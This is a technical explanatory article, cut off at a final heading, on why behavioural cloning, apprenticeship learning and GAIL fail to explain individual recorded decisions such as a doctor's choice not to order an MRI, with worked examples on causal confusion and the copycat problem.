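# Why imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning do not explain individual decisions, and the transparent alternatives

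## What it takes to explain one recorded decision

Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning are families of machine-learning methods that start from a record of someone's behaviour. Imitation learning produces a program that acts as the person did. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the person's goal, in the form of a scoring rule under which the recorded actions make sense. Both are used mainly to build machines that can do what the person did. A smaller line of research, much of it about doctors, uses the same kind of record to find out how the person decides.

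Suppose a doctor sees a patient with memory trouble every six months. At each visit the doctor rates the impairment on a standard scale and can order a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the brain, which often helps to diagnose Alzheimer's disease but is expensive. At one visit the doctor orders no scan, and someone who later reads the file asks why.

In *Explaining by Imitating* (2023, first presented in 2021), Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues describe a real patient of this kind. The patient had no scan at the first two visits. The researchers estimate that the scan at the third visit made cognitive impairment nearly certain, and remark that the doctor could have known this twelve months earlier. The file holds ratings and scan results but no reasons for the doctor's decisions, so any answer to the reader's question has to be a reconstruction.

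### The case in the field's own terms

Records like this one are called *demonstrations*, which are sequences of observations and actions by the person under study. At visit t, the doctor observes z_t (the rating and the result of any scan at the previous visit) and then takes action a_t ("scan" or "no scan"). The *history* h_t is everything the doctor has observed and done before deciding at visit t, including z_t. Some papers treat z_t separately and don't count it as part of the history.

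A *policy* π gives the probability of each action a after each history h, written π(a | h). If π(scan | h) = 0.3, about 30 in 100 patients with exactly this history get a scan. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) describes what researchers estimate here as a pattern aggregated over physicians and patients, so the policy represents many doctors rather than one.

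The doctor never sees the disease, only ratings and images that it influences. This is called *partial observability*. The true state s is hidden, so the doctor has to infer it from the history. The result is a *belief* b, a probability for each possible state. With three states, it might be 0.8 for normal functioning, 0.15 for mild cognitive impairment and 0.05 for dementia. The belief a doctor forms from a history depends on assumptions, which can be wrong, about the *environment dynamics*, meaning how the disease progresses and which ratings and scan results each stage tends to produce.

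A *reward function* R(s, a) puts a number on each combination of state and action, and the usual assumption is that the decision-maker tries to make the long-run total as large as possible. The *Q-value* of an action is the long-run total to expect from taking that action now and acting well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, E is an average over the states that might come next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives these standard definitions. Under partial observability, the belief b replaces the state s.

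Suppose a scan costs 1 unit, and scanning an impaired patient early saves 3 units of later harm. If the doctor believes with probability p that the patient is impaired, the Q-value of scanning exceeds the Q-value of not scanning by 3p − 1, so a scan is worth ordering when p is above one third. A doctor who puts p at 0.2 orders no scan, because the difference is −0.4. A second doctor puts p at 0.6 but thinks an early scan saves only 1.5 units. The difference is then 1.5 × 0.6 − 1 = −0.1, so this doctor orders no scan either. Their files look the same, even though the first doctor thought the patient was probably well and the second thought the patient was probably ill but saw little point in confirming it.

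### Four aims for one record

Hüyük and colleagues separated understanding an expert's behaviour from two older aims, replicating the expert's actions and matching the expert's returns (the rewards collected over time). *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) restated the distinction. Both papers treat recovering a reward function mostly as a means of matching returns. It should count as a fourth aim, because a recovered reward looks so much like a motive that people are tempted to read it as an explanation. Each of the four aims gives something different to the person holding the file.

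Imitation learning aims to replicate actions, so it gives a probability, such as a 70% chance that doctors skip the scan after this history. Apprenticeship learning aims to match performance, so it gives a policy that does as well as the doctor overall, perhaps in early diagnoses for a given number of scans. That policy may still scan this patient, whom the doctor did not scan, and skip another. Recovering a reward function shows how much doctors seem to want to avoid scans and late diagnoses. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and even the right one would apply to the whole task rather than to this visit. Describing how the doctor chose each action would give the steps that lead from this patient's ratings to the decision not to scan.

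Jarrett and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between *normative* models, which specify the best behaviour under some standard, and *descriptive* models, which capture behaviour as it is. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acted optimally, or nearly so, and then looks for the reward that makes this true. If a doctor overlooked something, these methods therefore attribute the decision to odd priorities or treat it as noise. A reward alone also does not show how aggressive or flexible a clinician is, which a colleague would want to know.

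Hüyük and colleagues set three conditions for a method that aims at understanding decisions. It must be transparent by design, so that a domain expert can find in it the factors behind an individual decision. It must handle partial observability. And it must learn *offline*, from existing records only. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) explain in *POETREE* that this last condition is needed because experimenting with policies on patients would be unethical and impractical.

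Partial observability makes transparency harder to achieve, because decisions then depend on the patient's history. If doctors acted on today's rating alone, and the rating had three levels, a table with three rows would hold the entire policy. A table that covers histories needs far more rows. In the scan data, each visit has 12 possible outcomes (three ratings times four scan results, counting "not ordered" as a result), so three visits allow 12³ = 1,728 different sequences. Hüyük and colleagues had 1,626 patients after cleaning the data, fewer than one per sequence. The common solution is a recurrent neural network, which compresses the history into a list of numbers and updates the list at every visit. It can handle long histories, but it is a *black box*, meaning that clinicians can't interpret those numbers.

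### Four tests for an explanation

Whatever a method returns, four questions decide whether it explains the missing scan.

1. Does the account name the factors at work in this case?
2. Does it answer a *contrastive question*, one of the form "why this action rather than that one?"
3. Does it say what would have changed the action?
4. Is it *faithful*, meaning that it describes the process that produced the decision, and not just a rule that fits?

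Naming the factors means naming them for this patient. "Doctors weigh impairment against cost" holds at every visit. "The rating was normal, and the last scan showed a hippocampus of average volume" is about this one. (The hippocampus is a brain region that shrinks as Alzheimer's disease advances.)

The reader of the file usually has a contrastive question in mind, such as why the doctor did not order a scan. An answer has to compare ordering the scan with not ordering it. This is easy for the first toy doctor, because the scan cost 1 unit and the expected saving was only 0.6 units.

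A separate question is what would have changed the action. Saulières describes a counterfactual explanation as one that identifies which part of the input must change for the output to change, and notes that such methods are under-represented in research on explaining artificial agents. In the toy case, the doctor would have ordered a scan had p been above one third. But p is not in the file, so a useful answer has to trace the change to something that is, such as a rating of "questionable" where the doctor recorded "normal". A method that supplies two Q-values but no readable link from them to the observations can therefore contrast the two actions well and still answer this question poorly.

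Faithfulness is the most demanding of the four. The two toy doctors have incompatible reasons, yet both sets of reasons fit the file perfectly. Jarrett and colleagues point to the underlying general result that we cannot infer anything useful from behaviour alone without some assumption about how the decision-maker plans. Every method in the field therefore relies on assumptions, and its explanations can be no better than those assumptions.

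In a survey, Hüyük and colleagues showed nine clinicians a picture of a patient's history in which an MRI scan shifts the doctor's belief towards mild cognitive impairment. One clinician liked the picture but disagreed with its account of the scan, writing that under international guidelines an MRI is meant to exclude other causes of impairment, such as ones that call for surgery. The clinician suspected that a slightly worse rating had prompted the scan, and thought that the ratings had revealed the condition anyway. The clinician had not treated the patient, so this account is also a guess, but it fits the scan order at least as well. The episode shows that an expert can find an account easy to read and still think it false.

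### Explaining the model, explaining the doctor

Faithfulness can fail in two places. An explanation can misdescribe the model, and the model can misdescribe the doctor.

The first failure is a risk with any *post-hoc explanation*, an account that someone produces afterwards for a model they cannot read directly. Two popular tools for this are LIME, which fits a simple rule to a black box's outputs near one case, and SHAP, which divides the credit for one output among the inputs. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington et al., 2024) observes that recurrent networks make the results of both harder to interpret, because at every step the network also depends on its hidden summary of the past. A clinician learns nothing from credit assigned to that summary.

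A *transparent model* is one whose parameters and steps can be read as the reasons for its output, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few measurements. It therefore needs no separate explanation, which could differ from how the model produced that output.

Transparency does not address the second failure. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning. A researcher can at least change such an agent's input and run its policy again, which is impossible with the doctor. Hüyük and colleagues built a model, INTERPOLE, that uses beliefs and the boundaries between them to describe how a person is "effectively" behaving. They do not claim that it identifies anyone's real intentions. Such a description is less than most people mean by "why", but it is enough for some purposes. For example, a hospital can check whether a doctor treated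 this patient like similar patients without knowing what the doctor was thinking.

A model of typical behaviour gives its least satisfying explanations when the doctor departs from the pattern. Pace and colleagues found that in 8.4 per cent of the visits in the scan data, their model predicted an MRI with 90 per cent certainty and the doctor ordered none. They suggest that such visits may reveal flaws in the recorded care, but they could equally reflect a reason that was never recorded. Readers would most want these decisions explained, and such a model can tell them little more than that the decisions were unusual.

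### The two record collections, and how researchers score a model

Most experiments on transparent models of doctors' decisions use the same two data sources. One is the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study with sites across the United States and Canada. For each six-monthly visit, the model uses the patient's Clinical Dementia Rating (normal, questionable or severe) and the previous visit's MRI result (no scan, or a hippocampal volume below average, average or above average) to predict whether an MRI follows. Hüyük and colleagues started with 1,737 patients and kept 1,626, typically with three consecutive visits each. Pace and colleagues used 1,625, while Matsson and colleagues and Deuschel and colleagues each used 1,605.

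The second source is MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and the decision is whether to prescribe antibiotics. Pace and colleagues used data on 4,222 patients over up to six time steps, with eight measurements: temperature, white blood cell count, heart rate, haematocrit, haemoglobin, blood pressure, creatinine and potassium. Deuschel and colleagues used 4,195 patients and dropped haemoglobin, which nearly duplicates haematocrit. Matsson and colleagues also used MIMIC-III, but they studied how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis, so their MIMIC-III results can't be compared with the antibiotic results.

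The usual score for the predictions is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher chance of a scan to a randomly chosen visit where the doctor ordered one than to a randomly chosen visit where the doctor did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

A model can have a high AUROC without explaining the decisions it predicts. In data on rheumatoid arthritis, Matsson and colleagues found that models given only a patient's previous treatment had an AUROC of about 0.95. The models predict well because doctors mostly continue a treatment they have started, but this doesn't explain why they started it.

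On ADNI, Matsson and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of only 0.6 to 0.7, which suggests that the recorded variables do not fully account for who gets a scan. Their method assumes that the record contains all the direct causes of each action, but they acknowledge that in practice they had only the variables that were measured. They suspect that the missing causes include differences between institutions and practitioners.

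The study's rules may be a further cause. ADNI's *Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Protocol* (2005) sets out a non-treatment study of the disease's natural course, not ordinary care. It schedules scans at months 0, 6, 12 and 24 for people with Alzheimer's disease, and at months 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 36 for people with mild impairment. That phase planned for 800 participants, so a data set of 1,737 must include people from later phases. ADNI (2010) wrote a separate protocol for the second phase. Under the rules in force from May 2014, many participants attend every year but have an MRI only every second year, and the clinic visit at month six includes no MRI.

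Some of the recorded "decisions" not to scan are therefore probably not decisions by a doctor, though it is unclear how many. At those visits, there was no scan because the study's schedule did not call for one, and these researchers did not include that schedule in their models' variables.

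## Behavioural cloning: copying actions

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It trains a model to predict the action taken in each recorded decision from the history before it. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same technique used to train programs to recognise objects from labelled photographs.

To clone the doctors in the scan data, a researcher first cuts each patient's file into pairs (h_i, a_i), one per visit, holding the history up to the decision and the action that followed. The researcher sets some patients aside for testing and chooses a family of policies π_θ, where θ stands for everything adjustable, such as the entries of a table, the splits of a tree or the weights of a neural network. A computer then searches for the θ under which the recorded actions are most probable:

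θ* = arg max over θ of Σ_i log π_θ(a_i | h_i)

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives this objective for cloning from histories. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a loss to minimise.

Suppose the policy is a table with one entry for each history, and the doctor ordered a scan at 30 of the 100 visits that share a history. If the entry for that history is p, these visits contribute 30 log p + 70 log(1 − p) to the score. This is largest at p = 0.3, so the cloned policy is just the observed frequency. Any input that helps predict the action raises the score, even if the doctor never looked at it.

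### Clones that people could read

Early clones were often decision trees. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues logged people's actions in a flight simulator and turned the logs into an autopilot. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the steps. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, producing about 90,000 recorded events. The researchers split every flight into seven stages. For each pilot and stage, they used the program C4.5 to grow four trees, one each for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps. They then pruned each tree until the plane no longer flew properly, and kept the smallest version that worked.

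One pilot's elevator rule for take-off is to pull back hard if the plane is moving and its nose is no more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and otherwise to hold the pitch level. This rule does well on three of the four tests for an explanation. It shows which factors were used (airspeed and the angle of the nose), why the action was to pull back rather than hold level (the plane was moving and its nose was still low), and what would have changed the action (a nose at 5 degrees).

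The clones may not faithfully reproduce how the pilot made decisions. People take at least a second to react, so the researchers paired each action with an earlier state of the simulator. Bain and Sammut acknowledge that they could not know what the pilot was responding to, and that pilots often prepare a response before the stimulus arrives. They also report that the rule sets were often large and hard to understand, and that the clones could fail entirely in unfamiliar situations.

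Even a readable clone that works well can misrepresent the person. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, distinguished clones that perform well from clones that make a skill explicit. A student learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. A tree with formulas at its leaves, learned from two of his runs, balanced the pole well but reversed the push about five times as often as he did. Bratko concluded that the tree gave little insight into the student's skill.

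Bratko then replaced the numbers with signs (leaning left or right, rotating left or right) and added the previous push as an input. The new tree came much closer to the student's style. It split first on the previous push. When the last push was to the left and the pole was not rotating right, the student pushed left again in all 85 cases. When the pole had begun to rotate right but had not yet passed upright, the student pushed left 62 times and right 35 times. The student switched direction in situations like this, and Bratko acknowledges that the tree does not make clear exactly when.

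Trees like these are transparent because a few named readings describe the whole situation, so a pilot can check a split such as "is the nose above 4 degrees?" When a recurrent network has to summarise the history, the nearest equivalent would be a split such as "is the seventeenth number in the summary above 0.3?", which a pilot or doctor could not check.

### Causal confusion

A clone can also predict an action from something that merely accompanies it, an error called *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other's images are the same, but with the dashboard covered. Both networks predict the driver's braking well. On the road, the second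 brakes for pedestrians, but the first does not, because it relies on the light, which comes on only after it brakes.

The light comes on because of braking, but in the recordings it predicts braking very well. Testing on more recordings can't expose the mistake, because the light works the same way in them.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control problems, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit printed on the game screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When the networks' own actions controlled the simulation or game, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong,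 the network with the extra digit had a lower prediction error but earned less reward.

The same pattern appears in driving results that de Haan and colleagues take from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who trained clones in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
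| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A good score on held-out records, AUROC included, is therefore no evidence that a clone uses the expert's reasons.

Statistical tests can fail to separate the inputs that cause an expert's action from those that are only correlated with it. De Haan and colleagues measured how many bits of information three inputs carry about the expert's action in MountainCar, where the true causes were known. The two true causes scored 0.377 and 0.707, while the previous action, which was irrelevant, scored 0.654, higher than one of the true causes. When the researchers took the previous state and action into account, all three scores fell below 0.03, and the standard test would have found no causes. This happens because the previous state and action fully determine the current state in MountainCar,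 so the current state provides no additional information.

Experiments did work. The researchers trained one network that could act on any subset of the inputs, then tested different subsets in the environment or asked the expert what to do in selected situations. In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes. Neither kind of experiment is possible when learning offline from patients' files.

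### Ten visits and one switch

In those experiments, the misleading input was always the previous action. Wen and colleagues call reliance on the previous action the *copycat problem* and argue that it explains many reported cases of causal confusion. They expect it when an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the clone can recover the previous action from its inputs. Medical treatment often meets both conditions, because doctors tend to continue a treatment and the patient's record usually lists it.

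Suppose a patient makes ten visits, and the doctor prescribes drug A at the first six and drug B at the last four. The first visit has no earlier action to repeat, which leaves nine decisions to predict. The rule "repeat the last action" correctly predicts visits 2 to 6 and 8 to 10, which is 8 of 9, or 89%. It misses visit 7, when the doctor switches drugs, which is the decision one would ask about.

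Now suppose the doctor switched because a blood marker had risen, and the file holds only a noisy measurement of the marker. A rule based on this measurement correctly predicts the switch but gets two other visits wrong, so it scores 7 of 9, or 78%. This is lower than the score of the rule that leaves out the marker, even though the marker was the doctor's reason for switching.

The ranking is the same when the clones predict probabilities. A clone that gives probability 8/9 to repeating the last action has a log-likelihood of 8 ln(8/9) + ln(1/9) ≈ −3.14. A clone that gives probability 7/9 to the marker rule's prediction has 7 ln(7/9) + 2 ln(2/9) ≈ −4.77, which is worse. A flexible model trained on thousands of patients could combine the two inputs and learn that the marker matters at switches. But switches are rare, so predicting them correctly improves the objective only slightly.

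The copycat clone therefore gives drug B a probability of 11% at visit 7. That probability is based only on the patient having been on drug A, which is a reason to expect drug A again.

At the other visits, the copycat answer may well be true. A brake light never causes braking, but a doctor may continue a drug because the patient already takes and tolerates it. This presumably helps explain why the previous treatment alone predicted so well in the arthritis data of Matsson and colleagues.

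Wen and colleagues tested whether clones controlling six simulated robots were copying their own past actions. In every task, past actions predicted the clone's next action better than they predicted the expert's. A walking clone fell over because its right knee stayed extended, and some running clones never started to move. Recurrent networks did not solve the problem. On the walking task, a recurrent clone earned a reward of 190, against 592 for a plain network that saw the last two observations together.

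Their remedy adds a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the clone's internal summary. Training penalises the clone for any information about the previous action that this network can recover beyond what the current action already reveals. The full method raised the walking reward to 1,296. On the Hopper task, the main part of the method raised the reward from 293 to 683, even though it made the error in predicting the expert's next action about ten times larger.

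The method depends on knowing in advance that the previous action is a nuisance. That is a fair assumption for a robot's knee, but it would be wrong for a doctor who has good reason to continue a drug, and the method would then partly erase a real cause of the decision.

### Attributions explain the clone

Larger data sets have not eliminated copycats. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) trained a clone to fly a simulated quadrotor through forests, using about 5.5 million frames from an expert controller. The clone's median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 of its test missions.

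Lee found out why by swapping the clone's inputs one at a time. Replacing the last command with one from another frame changed the clone's output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the clone copied the measured velocity instead.

These swaps are a simple form of feature attribution. They describe the clone faithfully, but applied to the expert they would wrongly imply that the expert barely looked at the trees while flying through a forest. LIME and SHAP have the same limitation when a researcher applies them to a clone of a doctor. If they attribute most of a prediction to the previous treatment, that shows the clone relies on it but provides no evidence about whether the doctor did too.

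### Looking where the expert looked

One reply is to record more than actions. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used people's eye movements as a clue to what they were using. They tracked the gaze of people playing 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes in total, and of people driving in a simulator for 71 minutes. From this they built a mask for every frame, brightest where the person was looking around that moment. The training objective is

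L = L_BC + λ · L_gaze

where L_BC is the ordinary cloning loss, L_gaze measures how far the mask differs from a map of the activity in the network's last image layer, and λ sets the balance between them. The eye tracker is needed only during training.

The theory behind the method assumes that gaze does not change when irrelevant features change. Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit that experts sometimes get distracted. They also point out that ignoring irrelevant features is not enough, since a policy that always takes the same action ignores them too.

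The method improved on plain cloning by an average of 13.0% on the ordinary games and 27.1% on versions with the previous action printed on the screen, as one would expect if gaze draws the network away from the printed digit. In the driving simulator, the improvement was 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. The activity maps also became easier to read. Before a left turn, for example, the network's activity centred on a cyclist, the oncoming cars and the road the car was about to enter.

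Such a map gives more information about the expert than an attribution on a plain clone, because it draws on the expert's gaze as well as their actions. But it shows where a person looked, not what they concluded. A doctor who studies a scan may come away reassured or alarmed. Training also pushes the map towards human gaze, so a resemblance between the two is not independent confirmation.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method does not address the copycat problem. In the ten-visit example, gaze might not help because a doctor probably reads the medication list at every visit, so an eye tracker would mark the previous treatment as relevant each time. The medical records in this field also list measurements and treatments but contain no eye-tracking data.

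### Correcting for what the record measures badly

Another reply uses causal inference to correct for flaws in the recorded data. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, study an expert whose action A_t depends on a recorded state S_t and on a hidden condition U_{t−1} from the previous step. The data contain only a noisy measurement W_{t−1} of that condition. Cloning estimates how often each action accompanies each recorded state. They point out that this doesn't show how the expert's action would change if someone set the state to a chosen value s.

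A clone can predict decisions from a rating that has no effect on them. Suppose doctors ignore the rating and order a scan only when a relative's account, which the file omits, worries them. They are worried at 60% of visits with a "questionable" rating and at 10% of visits with a "normal" one. A clone learns scan probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, as if the rating drove the decision. But changing the rating on the form would not change the doctors' decisions. If the two ratings are equally common, the probability of a scan after setting the rating to either value is 0.35.

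Bo and Ghassami's method, CausIL, treats the noisy measurement and the earlier recorded state as two clues to the hidden condition. It assumes that the earlier state affects the action only through the current state and the hidden condition, and that the measurement is unrelated to the recorded states once the hidden condition is fixed. On partly simulated data built from a 2019 collection of patient records, CausIL performed better than cloning when circumstances changed between training and use. But both assumptions involve the hidden condition, which was not recorded, so nobody can confirm them from the file.

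Even if they hold, the method only returns the action that experts would take most often in each recorded state, averaged over the hidden condition in the whole population. In the toy case, that action is "no scan" for both ratings, since 0.35 is below one half. This removes a false reason, but it does not explain why a particular patient did get a scan, because the method averages over the relative's account, which was the true reason.

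Other corrections require additional assumptions or interventions. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, draws on econometric methods for data with hidden causes, and warns that their assumptions may fail in real applications. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, restart a system from chosen initial states to find which inputs the clone should ignore. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this procedure never discards an input that influences the expert. However, it requires the ability to restart the system, which is possible with a simulated cart but not with a patient's illness.

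### When cloning does recover the causes

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. They argue that every variable in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues was observed, so there was no true confounding. In their account, the clone had too little data or too restrictive a model, and its small errors led it into situations that the expert rarely visited. If a clone errs with probability ε at each step, its total error over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε, because one mistake makes the next more likely. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning did very well on common benchmarks once they stopped restricting the model.

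The dispute is partly about words. De Haan and colleagues' results fit both readings, since some of their misled clones caught up when given more demonstrations. But the objection includes a precise statement of when cloning succeeds. That statement and a proof by de Haan and colleagues together show when a clone recovers the causes of an action.

1. The record contains every variable that influences both the inputs and the action. Then the probability of an action when someone sets the inputs to x equals its probability when the inputs merely happen to be x, or P(a | do(x)) = P(a | x).
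2. The data have full support, meaning that the relevant combinations of inputs all occur, including those in which a cause and its usual companion come apart.
3. The data are unlimited and the family of policies includes the expert's own rule. The clone then converges on P(a | x).

A clone that meets all three conditions correctly predicts what the expert would do under any setting of the inputs. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, such a model must also have the right set of causes. An attribution on the clone applies to the expert only in that case.

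A robot experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows how much the second condition matters. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls tended to occur against a white background. The clone succeeded 44% of the time. It often failed by pulling horizontally when the background was white, which made the upper book fall. Rebalancing the demonstrations to weaken the link between background and action raised success to 84%.

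Rebalancing does not address the first condition. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that methods which reweight or add situations do not change the observed relation between inputs and actions. If a hidden cause distorts that relation, the distortion remains. The same applies to methods that match the situations an expert visits, unless they use further information about the hidden cause.

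The scan data meet none of the three conditions. There are more possible three-visit sequences than patients, and the variables omit the study's scanning schedule. Even a perfect clone would leave some questions unanswered. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, sort questions into three levels: what one sees, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. They place "why?" at the third level. Meeting the three conditions takes a clone from the first level to the second, where it shows which entries in the file change the decision. It still does not show whether a doctor who ordered no scan thought the patient was well or thought the scan was not worth its cost.

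## Apprenticeship learning and GAIL: matching the expert's performance

Apprenticeship learning compares a model's totals with the expert's, such as how many scans each orders and how many cases of disease each finds, whereas behavioural cloning compares them one decision at a time. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) developed the approach for tasks like driving, which people do well without being able to write down a scoring rule. A driver trades off speed, following distance and choice of lane, and Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could not confidently weight these factors themselves.

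### Feature expectations

The method needs a list of k *features*, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a situation, such as whether the car has just hit another one. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is the list of features in state s, and w is the list of unknown weights, whose sizes add up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the discounted feature totals it builds up on average:

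μ(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t) ]

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the long-run reward of a policy is the same weighted sum of its totals, w · μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal rewards, whatever the weights. If the totals are only close, within a distance ε, the rewards are close too:

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε

Here π_E is the expert's policy. The bound holds for every permitted w, so the apprentice doesn't need to know the expert's weights. The expert doesn't have to be optimal either, since the apprentice can match a mediocre driver just as well. If the features leave out part of what the expert cares about, the possible shortfall grows with the size of that part.

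### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng give two ways to find a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. The simpler one, the projection method, treats feature expectations as points in space and moves step by step towards the expert's point, μ_E.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations. Call this point m.
2. Set the weights to w = μ_E − m, the direction from the current point to the expert's.
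3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w · φ, and compute its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from m to this new point, and move m to the place on the line nearest to μ_E.
5. Stop if m is within ε of μ_E. Otherwise return to step 2.

The final point usually lies between the policies found along the way. To reach it, the apprentice picks one of these policies at random, with suitable probabilities, at the start of each run and follows it to the end. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than k/((1 − γ)²ε²). They also suggest that a designer could inspect the policies and choose one.

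Abbeel and Ng tested apprenticeship learning in a driving simulator, after one of them had demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The learned policies looked like the demonstrated styles, but the weights behind them are a poor guide to the driver's motives. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learned weights include a small positive reward for collisions, which would mean that the driver slightly preferred to crash. Abbeel and Ng found that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but they point out that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

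### Two patients, one total

Suppose two kinds of patients, A and B, are equally common, and every patient has a 30% chance of being ill. The features are whether the patient gets a scan and whether the scan finds the illness.

| | Expert | Apprentice |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | always scans | never scans |
| Patient B | never scans | always scans |
| Scans per patient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cases found per patient | 0.15 | 0.15 |

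If a scan costs 1 unit and finding a case is worth 5, both earn 5 × 0.15 − 0.5 = 0.25 units per patient, and their earnings would also be equal at any other values. This is a perfect match by the standard of apprenticeship learning, even though the two disagree about every patient.

The projection method can even return a policy that scans patients at random. Suppose it starts from the policy of scanning nobody, whose totals are (0, 0). The expert's totals are (0.5, 0.15), so these numbers become the first weights, and they reward scanning for its own sake. The best policy under these weights is to scan everybody, with totals of (1, 0.3). The expert's totals lie exactly halfway between those of the two policies, so the method stops after one round. It returns a policy that tosses a coin for each patient and scans on heads. The result of the toss is then the complete and faithful explanation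 of why this apprentice scanned a particular patient.

The expert presumably had some reason to prefer A, but these two features can't express it. Adding a feature such as "patient A gets a scan" would separate the expert from both apprentices. Abbeel and Ng mention the extreme case, in which every combination of state and action has its own feature, so the totals record how often the agent takes each action in each state.

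### GAIL: matching every situation

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built their method, GAIL, on this fuller record, which researchers call the *occupancy measure*:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

The sum is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under π. In the example, the expert has 0.5 at (A, scan) and 0.5 at (B, no scan), while the first apprentice has 0.5 at each of the other two combinations, so the two no longer match at all.

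The occupancy measure also determines the policy, which feature expectations do not. Dividing the count for one action by the count for all actions in that state gives

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s, a′)

For the expert and patient A, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1, so the expert always scans A. For a state the expert never visits, the formula gives 0/0. A perfect match therefore determines the policy only in states the expert visits.

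An exact match is a bad target when recordings are few. Most combinations then have a count of zero, and a learner that matched the zeros would avoid everything the expert happened not to do on record. GAIL uses a softer comparison, which Ho and Ermon took from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the policy produces behaviour, and the second network, the *discriminator* D, estimates the probability that a given pair of state and action came from the learner. Training looks for the policy that minimises, and the discriminator that maximises,

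E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets the weight of that term. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks. With λ at zero and the best possible discriminator, the expression equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical.

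Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D rises on the learner's pairs and falls on the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy to make log D smaller, which moves it towards behaviour that the discriminator cannot tell from the expert's. A technique called trust region policy optimisation keeps each adjustment small.

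The first step requires many live trials. Ho and Ermon needed about as many as it had taken to train their simulated experts from the true reward. That rules the method out for patients, but live trials can expose a policy's mistakes. For example, the driving network that braked only when a dashboard light was on would fail to brake for pedestrians in live trials, and a discriminator could detect this because the expert always braked for them.

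The original tests used nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It equalled the expert at making a humanoid walk, where cloning never got beyond 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching movement. On a four-legged walker called Ant, two methods that matched hand-picked features did worse than random actions. Ho and Ermon's analysis suggests that such methods can fail when no weighting of the chosen features explains the expert's behaviour well.

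### What GAIL leaves to read

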